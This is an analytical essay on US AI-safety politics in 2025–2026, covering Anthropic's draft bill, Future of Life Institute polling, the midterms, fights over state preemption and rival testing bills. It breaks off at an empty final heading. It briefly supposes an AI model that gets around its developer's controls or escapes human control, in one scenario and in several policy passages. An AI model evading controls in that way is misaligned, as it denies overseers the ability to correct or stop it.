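The argument over the draft bill is the best evidence on this, and it supports both sides. Anthropic used its access to Congress to offer a text that many of its longtime allies thought too weak. But within four days of the leak, it promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Public criticism worked quickly, probably because Anthropic cared what safety researchers thought of it. Nolan describes these researchers as among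 the company's closest allies for most of its history, and many of its first employees came from among them. If the break between them and Anthropic becomes permanent, the same criticism may have less effect.

### What three organisations asked of Congress

The practical difference between these approaches is clearest in the laws their supporters proposed. The Institute campaigns in public and wants to keep AI companies at a distance, the Center for AI Policy mostly advised congressional staff, and Anthropic relied on its standing as a leading developer. The details of Anthropic's draft come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Center for AI Policy's bill, from 2025, is at least a year older than the other two.

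| Organisation | What it proposed | When the government could block a system |
|---|---|---|
| The Institute, December 2026 | Independent safety tests before use or deployment | Until it passed the tests; permanently for the most dangerous systems |
| Center for AI Policy, April 2025 | Compulsory private audits, checked by a small government office | Whenever an audit did not satisfy the office |
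| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Periodic checks by registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |

Suppose evaluators find that a new model sometimes gets around its developer's controls. They think it could cause a disaster within two years, but can't say one is imminent. Under the Institute's bill, the developer could not put the model into use until it had passed the tests. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, officials could block it if the audit didn't satisfy them. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would probably have to let it go ahead. The Institute puts the burden of proof on the developer, while Anthropic puts it on the government. This difference matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a system is.

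Some campaigners have instead worked with AI companies' staff, as Encode did on the AI workers' statement of July 2026. The statement's request for tools to verify a slowdown was modest enough for OpenAI to endorse, but a government would need those tools before it could enforce a prohibition.

Expert advice also produced some small results. The Center for AI Policy, with about six full-time staff on average, held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Green-Lowe says three offices accepted its changes to their bills, including a change to keep safety officials financially independent. None of those bills passed. Outsiders can't check how much his advice mattered, because he could not name the offices without breaking Washington's norms. He was also writing to ask for donations.

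Still, his account supports part of the Institute's strategy. He wrote that staff often asked what some other group thought of his proposals, because most offices only want to support a bill that has a good chance of passing. He also thought Congress would probably ignore an organisation that could not say whom it represented, so he had started recruiting students at 25 colleges and was looking for teachers, psychologists and firefighters. At the time of his appeal, his organisation had 30 days to find new funding or close.

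## Whether voters want what the coalition asks for

Congressional offices want to know whom an organisation represents, and the Institute says it speaks for most voters in both parties. Its polls show large majorities for strict rules on AI, and polls by organisations with no stake in the campaign mostly show the same. It is much less certain that many people would change their vote over the issue.

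### The Institute's two polls

Shortly before it released the superintelligence statement, the Institute had the firm Bryson Gillette survey 2,000 American adults online. The interviews took place from 29 September to 5 October 2025, and the margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. The main results appear in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025):

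- 64 percent thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it.
- 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 12 percent opposed strong regulation.
- 64 percent supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until its developers could prove it safe.
- 5 percent wanted companies to develop it "as quickly as possible".

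The 64 percent who opposed building superhuman AI for now include 30 percent of adults who thought nobody should ever build it, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). That leaves about 34 percent who would allow it after proof of safety, and only they hold the position in the superintelligence statement. Stuart Russell and Johnnie Moore, who both signed the statement, are divided in much the same way.

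The 5 percent figure probably understates support for the way companies work now. The Institute described this 5 percent as supporting "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but the pollster counted 16 percent of adults as "bought in" to superhuman AI. That larger group includes people who would let companies develop it through normal business processes, which is roughly what happens today. Opponents still outnumbered the larger group by four to one.

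Bryson Gillette reported the party breakdown on the policy questions mainly as rankings. Democrats and Republicans both favored heavily regulated development most. Democrats' second choice was regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, while Republicans' was regulation like that of software. These differ greatly in practice, since a company can usually sell software without permission. Max Tegmark's "FDA for AI" would end that freedom for advanced AI.

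The Institute polled 1,004 likely voters about the Declaration's principles on 19 and 20 February 2026, two weeks before publishing them. The sample came from online panels, and the margin of error was 4.7 points. The Institute does not name a polling firm in its summary. Respondents chose between six pairs of opposing statements and then rated the principles one by one. The table shows some of the ratings, in percent, from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026). Some rows add up to more than 100 because of rounding.

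| Principle | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Not sure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity must remain in control of AI | 67 | 16 | 14 | 4 |
| Operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly | 69 | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| Companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment | 66 | 11 | 13 | 10 |
| Executives should face criminal penalties in the worst cases | 61 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
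| No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | 45 | 24 | 24 | 9 |
| Society should share the benefits of AI broadly | 41 | 26 | 25 | 8 |

Adding the two kinds of agreement gives the Institute's headline figures of 83 percent for human control, 77 percent for protecting children and 69 percent for prohibiting superintelligence. A clear majority of voters support the prohibition, but less firmly than they support the off-switch. Fewer than half strongly agreed with it and nearly a quarter were not sure, which is understandable for a technology that does not exist yet.

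The poll's broadest question asked voters to choose between the coalition's vision of AI and fast, lightly regulated development. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), 89 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 73 percent of Trump voters chose the coalition's vision. Only 14 percent of Trump voters chose the alternative. The Institute says the same pattern held for the other questions, but its summary gives no separate figures for them.

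### How the wording raises agreement

One of the six pairs was about control. Statement A was that AI must stay under human control, that people should decide what to delegate to it, understand what it is doing and be able to stop it, and that powerful AI should have "a dependable off-switch" and builders who are honest about its abilities. Statement B was that AI should "run with more independence because speed and scale matter", that mandatory oversight blocks useful systems, and that safety should come from good engineering, monitoring and quick repairs. Seventy-seven percent chose A, 11 percent chose B, and 12 percent were not sure.

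Statement A combines several attractive ideas and mentions no drawbacks, while Statement B begins with an idea that even many opponents of regulation would reject. A voter who wants both an off-switch and light regulation has to pick one statement, and will probably pick A because giving up the off-switch sounds worse. The Institute can then count that voter as a supporter, although Statement A doesn't mention a law, a regulator or a penalty, and an AI executive who opposed every bill in Congress could also choose it.

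Pollsters could ask a harder question about one policy and its likely drawbacks. For example, should the government stop a company from releasing a new AI system until independent experts have tested it, even if this delays some medical advances and helps Chinese companies catch up? Support would probably fall, but the answer would be more useful to a senator, whose opponents would mention those drawbacks in an election.

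The ratings of single principles have a different problem, which is that "agree" is the coalition's answer to nearly all of them. Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, especially on subjects they know little about, and these ratings count them as supporters. The October survey may contain an example. In the group that knew least about what AI can do, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 39 percent supported unrestricted development, and some of them probably said yes to both.

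Some answers in February also look careless. Between 1 and 4 percent of respondents strongly disagreed with each principle in the first group, on human control, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the principles on children, relationships and personal liberty. Some respondents had probably stopped reading closely by then, since it is hard to believe that 8 percent of likely voters strongly want companies to be free to exploit children. They are too few to overturn a majority of 77 percent, but careless answers can inflate agreement as easily as disagreement.

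Some of the allies' polls are no better. The Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), conducted for Demand Progress, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" within a few years, and gave biological weapons and blackmail as examples. Sixty-three percent said yes. Because the question asked only what could happen, the 17 percent who said no are more surprising. The Institute for Family Studies asked whether Congress should give priority to protecting children or to keeping states from regulating AI companies, and the Future of Life Institute reported that both parties chose children. Few people would choose otherwise, and the question made respondents choose between two things Congress could do together.

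### Polls by other organisations

The best comparison is Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. Pew takes no side in the campaign and was interviewing people on the same days as the Institute. Sixty-three percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right, and 2 percent thought it was too slow. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 percent expected a positive one. Pew's question on pace was short and neutral, and the results were close to the Institute's, so loaded wording can't account for most of the public's unease.

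Other polls support this. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI, and in February YouGov (2026) found that 58 percent of Americans trusted AI little or not at all. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which majorities across party lines said the government had not done enough to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June majorities of likely voters in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off-switch for the most powerful systems. The institute favours regulation, so its results are weaker evidence than Pew's.

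None of these results is direct evidence of support for a prohibition on superintelligence. When Pew Research Center asked people what kind of AI first came to mind, 29 percent named chatbots and 8 percent named robots or science fiction. Many of those who think AI is moving too fast may be thinking of ChatGPT, or of people they know who can't find a job.

Poll results on extinction depend heavily on the wording. In a March 2025 YouGov poll that the Future of Life Institute cites, 37 percent were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race, while 74 percent were concerned about the power of technology companies. A month later, political scientists who study partisanship found that 56 percent worried AI would threaten the future of humanity (Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). That wording is vaguer, and someone worried about lies or loneliness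 could agree with it. Far more people share the coalition's complaint about corporate power than the founders' fear of extinction when it is stated plainly.

Pew Research Center also found that 67 percent of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Fifty-nine percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. Many voters evidently want the government to control AI but doubt that it can, which is a problem for anyone who wants a new regulator. Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, similarly concluded from a survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 that the public was wary of government regulation but "clearly more wary" of AI without constraints. In the same survey, majorities in both parties supported a treaty to ban lethal autonomous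 weapons, one of the Institute's oldest demands.

An opponent of the coalition could use this distrust in an advertisement against a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The advertisement could attack the idea of another federal department and would hardly need to mention AI.

### How much the issue sways a vote

Political scientists call an issue salient if people care enough about it that it affects how they vote. Someone can tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules and then vote for a candidate who opposes them, because they prefer that candidate's position on taxes or abortion. The Seismic Foundation's finding that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI suggested that this could happen. To influence Congress, the Institute needs at least some voters for whom AI outweighs other issues.

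The 2026 midterms gave little sign of a large group like that. The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026)). About four in ten said the most important issue facing the country was the economy, and about three in ten said it was the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026)). That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, including immigration, health care and AI.

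Data centres are nearly an exception. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which over half of voters said data centres were a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community, nationally and in every closely fought Senate state. Most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, but those who did still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

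Even 2 percent of voters could decide a close Senate race if they would change sides over AI, and a national poll would barely detect them. Small groups can also matter in primaries, because few people vote in them and a union or a network of churches can bring out a large share of those who do. Randi Weingarten's "key demanding coalition" needs only organised voters like these, but a poll of what most people think can't show that the coalition has them.

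### The "Protect What's Human" campaign

The Institute tried to make the issue matter more to voters through advertising. On 9 February 2026 it launched "Protect What's Human", a campaign that could cost up to $8 million, more than the Institute had spent on all media and outreach in 2025. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, wrote that the campaign would start in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with an initial six- or seven-figure sum in each. Several of these states were considering new AI laws, and all five were due to elect a senator in November.

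The advertisements were about work and pride. They praised the hands that "carve, shape, teach and care", and argued that tools had always made people faster without replacing their users. They also said a machine can't "teach a son right from wrong". In the announcement, Anthony Aguirre accused Silicon Valley of designing technology to replace people and said the campaign was "pro-human", not against technology. Megan Garcia, the mother who sued Character.AI, said families, teachers and doctors, not machines, should care for children.

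Neither the announcement nor the advertising text in it mentioned superintelligence or extinction. That was sensible, given what voters say worries them, but it limits what the Institute could learn from the campaign. If the campaign worked, it would have produced support for protecting jobs and children, which legislators could do without regulating the most advanced systems.

Hardin announced no target for public opinion and no way to measure the advertisements' effect. He said that large majorities in the five states already supported regulating AI, so a later poll showing the same would not show that the advertisements had worked. To measure that, the Institute would have had to run them in some randomly chosen towns but not in others, and ask people in both how much AI mattered to their vote. The effect was probably small, because the whole $8 million would come to about 27 cents for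 each of the five states' roughly 30 million residents, and candidates and super PACs were also buying a great deal of airtime that year.

### The midterms as a test

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026. Two days later, Michael Kleinman, the Institute's head of US policy, gave its interpretation in *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026). He said that in both Republican and Democratic states "Americans embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI" and rebuked those who took Silicon Valley's money without proving themselves "pro-human". He named no candidates or races.

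His best example would be South Carolina, where Republicans normally win easily. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It was the AI industry's largest bet on a competitive general-election race. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also found that anger over data centres had helped Democrats in key races.

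But Democrats did well in many places that November, and a simpler explanation is that most voters were exhausted and exasperated by Donald Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Attitudes to AI also follow party lines more in Congress than among voters. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from one (a sceptic) to five (a booster), and on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, according to Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026). People who voted Democratic to punish Trump therefore often removed a supporter of data centres too, without having thought about the issue.

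One result counts against Kleinman's reading, because it suggests that candidates' party mattered more than their position on AI. Public First, the pro-safeguards network that Anthropic helps to fund, supported some Republicans too. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by AI money from either side lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI policy, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's.

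The June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district is just as hard to count as a win for either side. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores, the candidate the industry most wanted to beat, came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. No prominent candidate opposed AI regulation, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted it. The two men's campaigns do suggest that both thought supporting it was popular with Manhattan Democrats.

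The number of races that super PACs won and lost is also a poor guide to what voters want. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the next morning. But the cryptocurrency industry supplied about $170 million of the $250 million, including the $64 million it spent trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, so the count mostly reflects crypto spending.

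The industries' own figures mislead in the other direction. The largest crypto network, Fairshake, claimed a 92 percent success rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats, so its victories there are not evidence that voters like its policies.

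Its defeats are weak evidence of the opposite, because super PACs choose where to spend. Rouhandeh thought Graham received so much because the industry was desperate to keep its allies, not because she was an outstanding champion of AI. Candidates in trouble attract money from their friends and lose more often than others, even if no voter knows where the money came from. A fair comparison would match each Republican who had AI money with a similar Republican who had none, in an equally close race in a district with similar voting habits, and see who lost more support.

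Ballot measures avoid most of these difficulties because people vote on a question rather than a party. Stan reports that on the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state measures. This is the strongest electoral evidence of hostility to the AI industry. The places that held such votes probably had organised opposition already, so the result exaggerates the national mood, but the CBS exit polls also found big majorities on the same side.

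People can oppose a data centre because of its noise, its water use or their electricity bills while using a chatbot every day. The Declaration leaves out data centres, but Kleinman listed them among the industry's offences in his statement, alongside companions for children and replacements for workers. The Institute has good political reasons to welcome this anger. But a town's vote against a data centre doesn't show support for safety tests or a ban on superintelligence, and the company can build elsewhere.

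Politicians may still draw conclusions that the results don't strictly support. White argues that the crypto super PACs get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of them, and that their losses have reduced it. Leading the Future may have the same problem. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million left, and in October even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Republicans who watched Graham lose despite $4.8 million in support have less reason to think that the industry can protect them, whatever reasons South Carolina's voters had.

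## Whether the allies can agree on a law

The AI super PACs' defeats may have made politicians less afraid of the industry, but politicians still need a bill to vote for. The Institute's allies have been most united in defending state AI laws against Congress and the White House. They have found it much harder to agree on what a federal law should require, and the little that both left and right have endorsed in writing is mostly about testing AI systems.

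### The ten-year freeze

Congress can override, or preempt, state AI laws in several ways. A freeze suspends state laws without replacing them. A ceiling replaces them with federal rules that no state may exceed. A floor sets federal rules that any state may add to.

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year freeze on enforcing most state AI laws to Trump's main tax and spending bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill but said in June that she had not known about the freeze and would oppose the final version if the Senate left it in. Because the House had passed the bill by a single vote, her opposition alone could have defeated it.

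State politicians organised the broadest opposition. On 3 June, 260 state lawmakers from both parties and all 50 states wrote to Congress against the freeze. They might disagree about how to regulate AI and still agree that Congress should not take the decision away from them. The freeze would have suspended state laws on subjects such as political deepfakes and AI in hiring, and Congress was offering nothing in return.

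In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the provision to deny federal broadband money to states that kept regulating AI. Marsha Blackburn negotiated with him to shorten the freeze to five years, with exceptions for laws on children and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, but then abandoned the deal because she thought the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

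Senators agreed less than that total suggests. Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost, since a senator gains little by defending a provision that is about to fail. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and needed only a simple majority for a budget bill, so four Republican defections were enough to defeat the freeze. Blackburn might also have accepted preemption once Congress had passed protections of its own.

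The Institute opposed the freeze, but left and right had united to defend state laws before the Institute had a coalition. The vote came almost four months before it published the superintelligence statement and almost seven before the meeting in New Orleans. That spring, the Institute itself was asking for national rules. In March 2025, Van Beek (2025), in *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, asked the White House for a moratorium on AI systems that might escape human control, including any that could improve or copy themselves, and for a compulsory off-switch in all advanced AI. He presented these measures as a way to keep the presidency from losing power to an out-of-control machine. Trump's plan that July included neither. The Institute defended state laws for the next year and a half, partly because the federal government offered nothing better.

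### From an executive order to a federal floor

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican leaders made another attempt in November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, hoped to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Institute and members of both parties objected, and the leaders left it out.

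Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order. He can only make the law expensive to keep, and the courts may still uphold it. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this argument within days. EPIC had a researcher in New Orleans the next month.

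The pressure may still have had some effect. Colorado had passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires companies to give notice. EPIC complained that this removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The governor had had doubts about the original law since signing it, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change.

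The White House also wanted a law from Congress. On 20 March 2026 it published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Two days later the Future of Life Institute (2026) called preemption without "meaningful guardrails" a "handout to Big Tech", and accused David Sacks of trying to block child safety legislation in Utah. This objection left room for preemption in exchange for strong federal rules. Ron DeSantis, who defends Florida's right to make its own laws, might reject that exchange. In May the Institute moved closer to his position when it signed the unions' letter in favour of a federal floor, which would let states pass stricter laws.

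In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC answered that the commission has no power to override state law.

In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan looked for a deal both parties could accept. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their first attempt, a June draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years. In return, developers would have had to publish safety information, report incidents, much as under the California and New York laws, and undergo regular audits by independent companies, according to LawAI, a think tank on AI law. Public Citizen, which had signed the Declaration, called the draft a "disastrous proposal",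 Gizmodo reported. J.B. Branch, Public Citizen's counsel on AI, complained that Congress would take away the states' tools and rely on federal frameworks "that do not yet exist".

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their laws on minors, companies that use AI but don't develop it, and general matters such as fraud. On 19 November, two weeks after the midterms, Trahan published a revision with "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it was more protective than the federal one.

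By 4 December Congress had three serious proposals on the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They were Trahan's revision, the MONITOR Act from Democratic senator Adam Schiff, and a draft SAFE AI Act from House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and House Republican Celeste Maloy. None would override stronger state laws. Eighteen months earlier the House had voted to suspend most state AI laws for a decade, so this was a large change in the allies' favour, though the Democrats' victory in November probably explains some of it.

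A federal floor can be hard to apply because somebody has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose federal law requires a developer to report a dangerous incident to a federal office within three days, while a state requires it to tell the public within ten. The state's deadline is later, but more people learn what happened. The developer could argue in court that the state's rule is weaker, and the state could argue the opposite.

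Some people who want strong rules think the states should not make them. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress must control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations. Their argument is stronger for systems that might escape control than for children's chatbots, because Tennessee can protect its own children but has little power over a laboratory in California and none over one in China.

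### Sanders and Bannon on China

The Institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and a day after Trump dismissed the idea. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both attacked the technology industry's power in their speeches, but they disagreed on China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. Curi quoted him as saying, "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology."

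Both men were trying to answer the White House's main objection, that an American pause would let China win. Sanders would get China to pause too, which would require some trust between rival governments and inspections that neither country has ever accepted in its AI laboratories. Bannon would make China unable to compete, but China makes its own chips, and a government under a technology blockade has less reason to sign a treaty. His plan to complete the quarantine before regulating AI at home could also postpone American regulation indefinitely, because smuggling never stops completely and someone could always say that the quarantine was unfinished.

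The two positions overlap more than they sounded in the speeches. The data centre bill that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 would restrict exports of advanced chips to any country without laws that protect humanity and workers from AI. China could presumably get the chips by passing such laws, an offer that Bannon did not make. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had also combined limits on China with rules at home in their 2023 outline for a law. The Office of Sen. Blumenthal's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* includes limits on sending AI models and hardware to China and Russia, along with transparency for consumers and strict limits on generative AI for children.

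Both wings could therefore vote for the same export controls. They would disagree if China offered to negotiate, because Sanders would be willing to trade the controls and Bannon would want to keep them. Anthony Aguirre's plan requires both the controls and a treaty. The allies have avoided the argument so far by leaving China out of the Declaration.

The Assembly also exposed a disagreement about which federal department should be responsible for AI safety. Trahan spoke in favour of her bill, which then still overrode some state laws, and said it should "just be the start". She wanted the Commerce Department to do the work so that it would be visible to the public "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal had chosen the Energy Department, which looks after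 America's nuclear weapons and has long experience of secret testing. Commerce would suit a consumer group that wants published results, while Energy might suit a conservative who worries about foreign spies.

Sanders made the event less bipartisan when he called Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing". He also criticised Congress under both parties, but Republican legislators would find it awkward to quote the speech. Any law would also need Trump's signature unless two-thirds of each chamber voted for it.

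### Stopping a bill and writing one

A coalition can stop a bill without agreeing about anything else, because a vote against it counts the same whatever the reason. Greene opposed the freeze because of states' rights, Blackburn because it might leave children unprotected, and consumer groups because it would have shielded companies from state regulators. Legislators drafting a law, however, have to choose one regulator, one set of penalties and one rule on state powers, and each choice can lose them supporters.

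The Senate's rules make the difference larger. Most legislation there needs 60 votes (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), so 41 senators can usually block a bill. Suppose 70 senators oppose a new freeze and want some federal rules on AI, but 15 of them refuse to create a new regulator and another 10 refuse to override state laws. A bill that did both would get 45 votes, which is enough to block another bill but 15 short of the number needed to pass.

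Negotiations in the Senate in 2026 ran into this problem. John Thune, the Republican leader, was working on a bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms that Senate aides gave to Reuters. Developers of the most advanced systems would have a legal duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

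This was close to what the Institute wanted, though it came from a surprising source. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called it the most likely route to action that year. But Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was outside the talks. She wanted independent testing and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September, and that Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement on the bill.

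Cruz had also cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety legislation. This is a small example of the competition for time that some critics of the Institute fear. Bannon's followers and the Institute for Family Studies might have been happy with his choice, but people worried about extinction had to wait.

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by then, including some to help the industry grow. Roll Call found that none had a critical mass of support. Democrats will decide which bills come up for a vote once they take control in January 2027, but they will still need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.

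### Three proposals for testing

Hawley and Blumenthal's risk evaluation bill, introduced in September 2025, is the oldest of the proposals that people from both wings support. It covers systems that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, ten times Aguirre's threshold for reporting and a tenth of his maximum. Their developers would have to take part in an Energy Department programme that would test for dangers including loss of control. A developer that refused could not legally deploy its system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would also recommend permanent rules to Congress.

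The bill is much narrower than the two senators' 2023 framework, which the Institute liked. *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, from the Institute and Encode Justice, supported federal licensing similar to the senators' proposal, to cover bias and manipulation as well as loss of control. The bill does not require a licence. A developer has to put its system through the tests but could lawfully release a system that did badly. Hawley said he was glad that the Trump administration was already doing some testing informally, and wanted to put "a little more process around it".

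On 16 September 2026, the day after the Assembly, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. ARI (2026), short for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, published the letter and signed it. So did the Future of Life Institute, Public Citizen, Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Demand Progress's campaigning arm and the Institute for Family Studies. They made three demands, which they called "the minimum threshold" for a federal law:

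- The government, not the companies, must set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators must examine the most advanced models, and companies must not be able to refuse. The examination should come before a company deploys a model, even inside its own offices.
- Federal law must be a floor, and states must remain free to go further.

The third demand would have ruled out the Senate negotiators' draft as Reuters described it, and the FRONTIER Act as it then stood. The signatories thought whistleblower protection and further rules on children's chatbots also deserved attention, but did not include them in the minimum. The table compares the letter and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill with the AI Threat Prevention Act, which the Institute itself proposed in December.

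| Question | Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Letter to Senate leaders, September 2026 | AI Threat Prevention Act, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test? | The Energy Department, with compulsory participation by developers | Independent evaluators | Independent testers |
| When? | Before deployment | Before internal or external deployment | Before use or deployment |
| Who decides whether a system is safe enough? | Nobody at first; Congress could make permanent rules later | The government sets the standards, through an agency still to be chosen | Not specified in the Institute's summary |
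| What is banned? | Deploying a covered system without taking part | No type of system | The most dangerous systems |
| Do states keep their powers? | Press accounts mention no override | Yes, above a federal floor | Not specified in the Institute's summary |

The proposals differ most on what should happen after a bad result. Hawley and Blumenthal would give Congress information. The letter's signatories wanted standards that a company could fail, but left the senators to decide the penalty. Only the Institute's proposal would ban a class of AI systems.

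The allies also disagree about what "independent" means, because it can mean independent of the company alone or of the government as well. Cantwell and the letter's signatories used the word without saying which they meant. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, while Schiff and Trahan would rely on outside organisations. A progressive who distrusts Trump's appointees might prefer outside organisations. A populist might ask who pays them, since an auditor that depends on AI companies for its income has a reason to be lenient.

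### The AI Threat Prevention Act

In its three-sentence summary of its bill, the Future of Life Institute warns that AI systems can enable cyberattacks, and could evade human control or help to build chemical and biological weapons. It points out that no federal law requires anyone to evaluate these risks before release, and proposes tests and a ban.

The requirement to test before use, and not only before deployment, is important because a company can use a system for months to write code or design its successor before it sells anything. A law that applied only to products would not cover that period. The letter's signatories had also covered it by asking for tests before internal deployment.

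The summary does not mention superintelligence or the superintelligence statement's two conditions for lifting the prohibition. The ban on "the most dangerous" systems may be meant to include superintelligence, but the phrase could equally refer to a much less capable model that reliably helps with a biological weapon. If Congress banned systems based on their test results, inspectors could apply the law today without defining a technology that does not exist yet. This also gives Republicans who care about national security a reason to read on, since the first two threats on the list are attacks an enemy might carry out.

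The summary also omits the campaign's other causes, with nothing on children, jobs, monopolies or the powers of the states. That makes the proposal easier to understand than the Declaration's 33 principles, but a union or a parents' group would have to support it for the sake of safety alone.

No legislator had introduced the bill by 5 December 2026, the day after its publication. The Institute names Hamza Chaudhry as the bill's only author and gives no sponsor or bill number. The timing suggests that the Institute is looking for sponsors in the new Congress, which begins in January. Until a member of Congress adopts the bill, its text is evidence of what the Institute wants, but not of whether the Institute's allies will vote or campaign for it.

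### What both wings have signed

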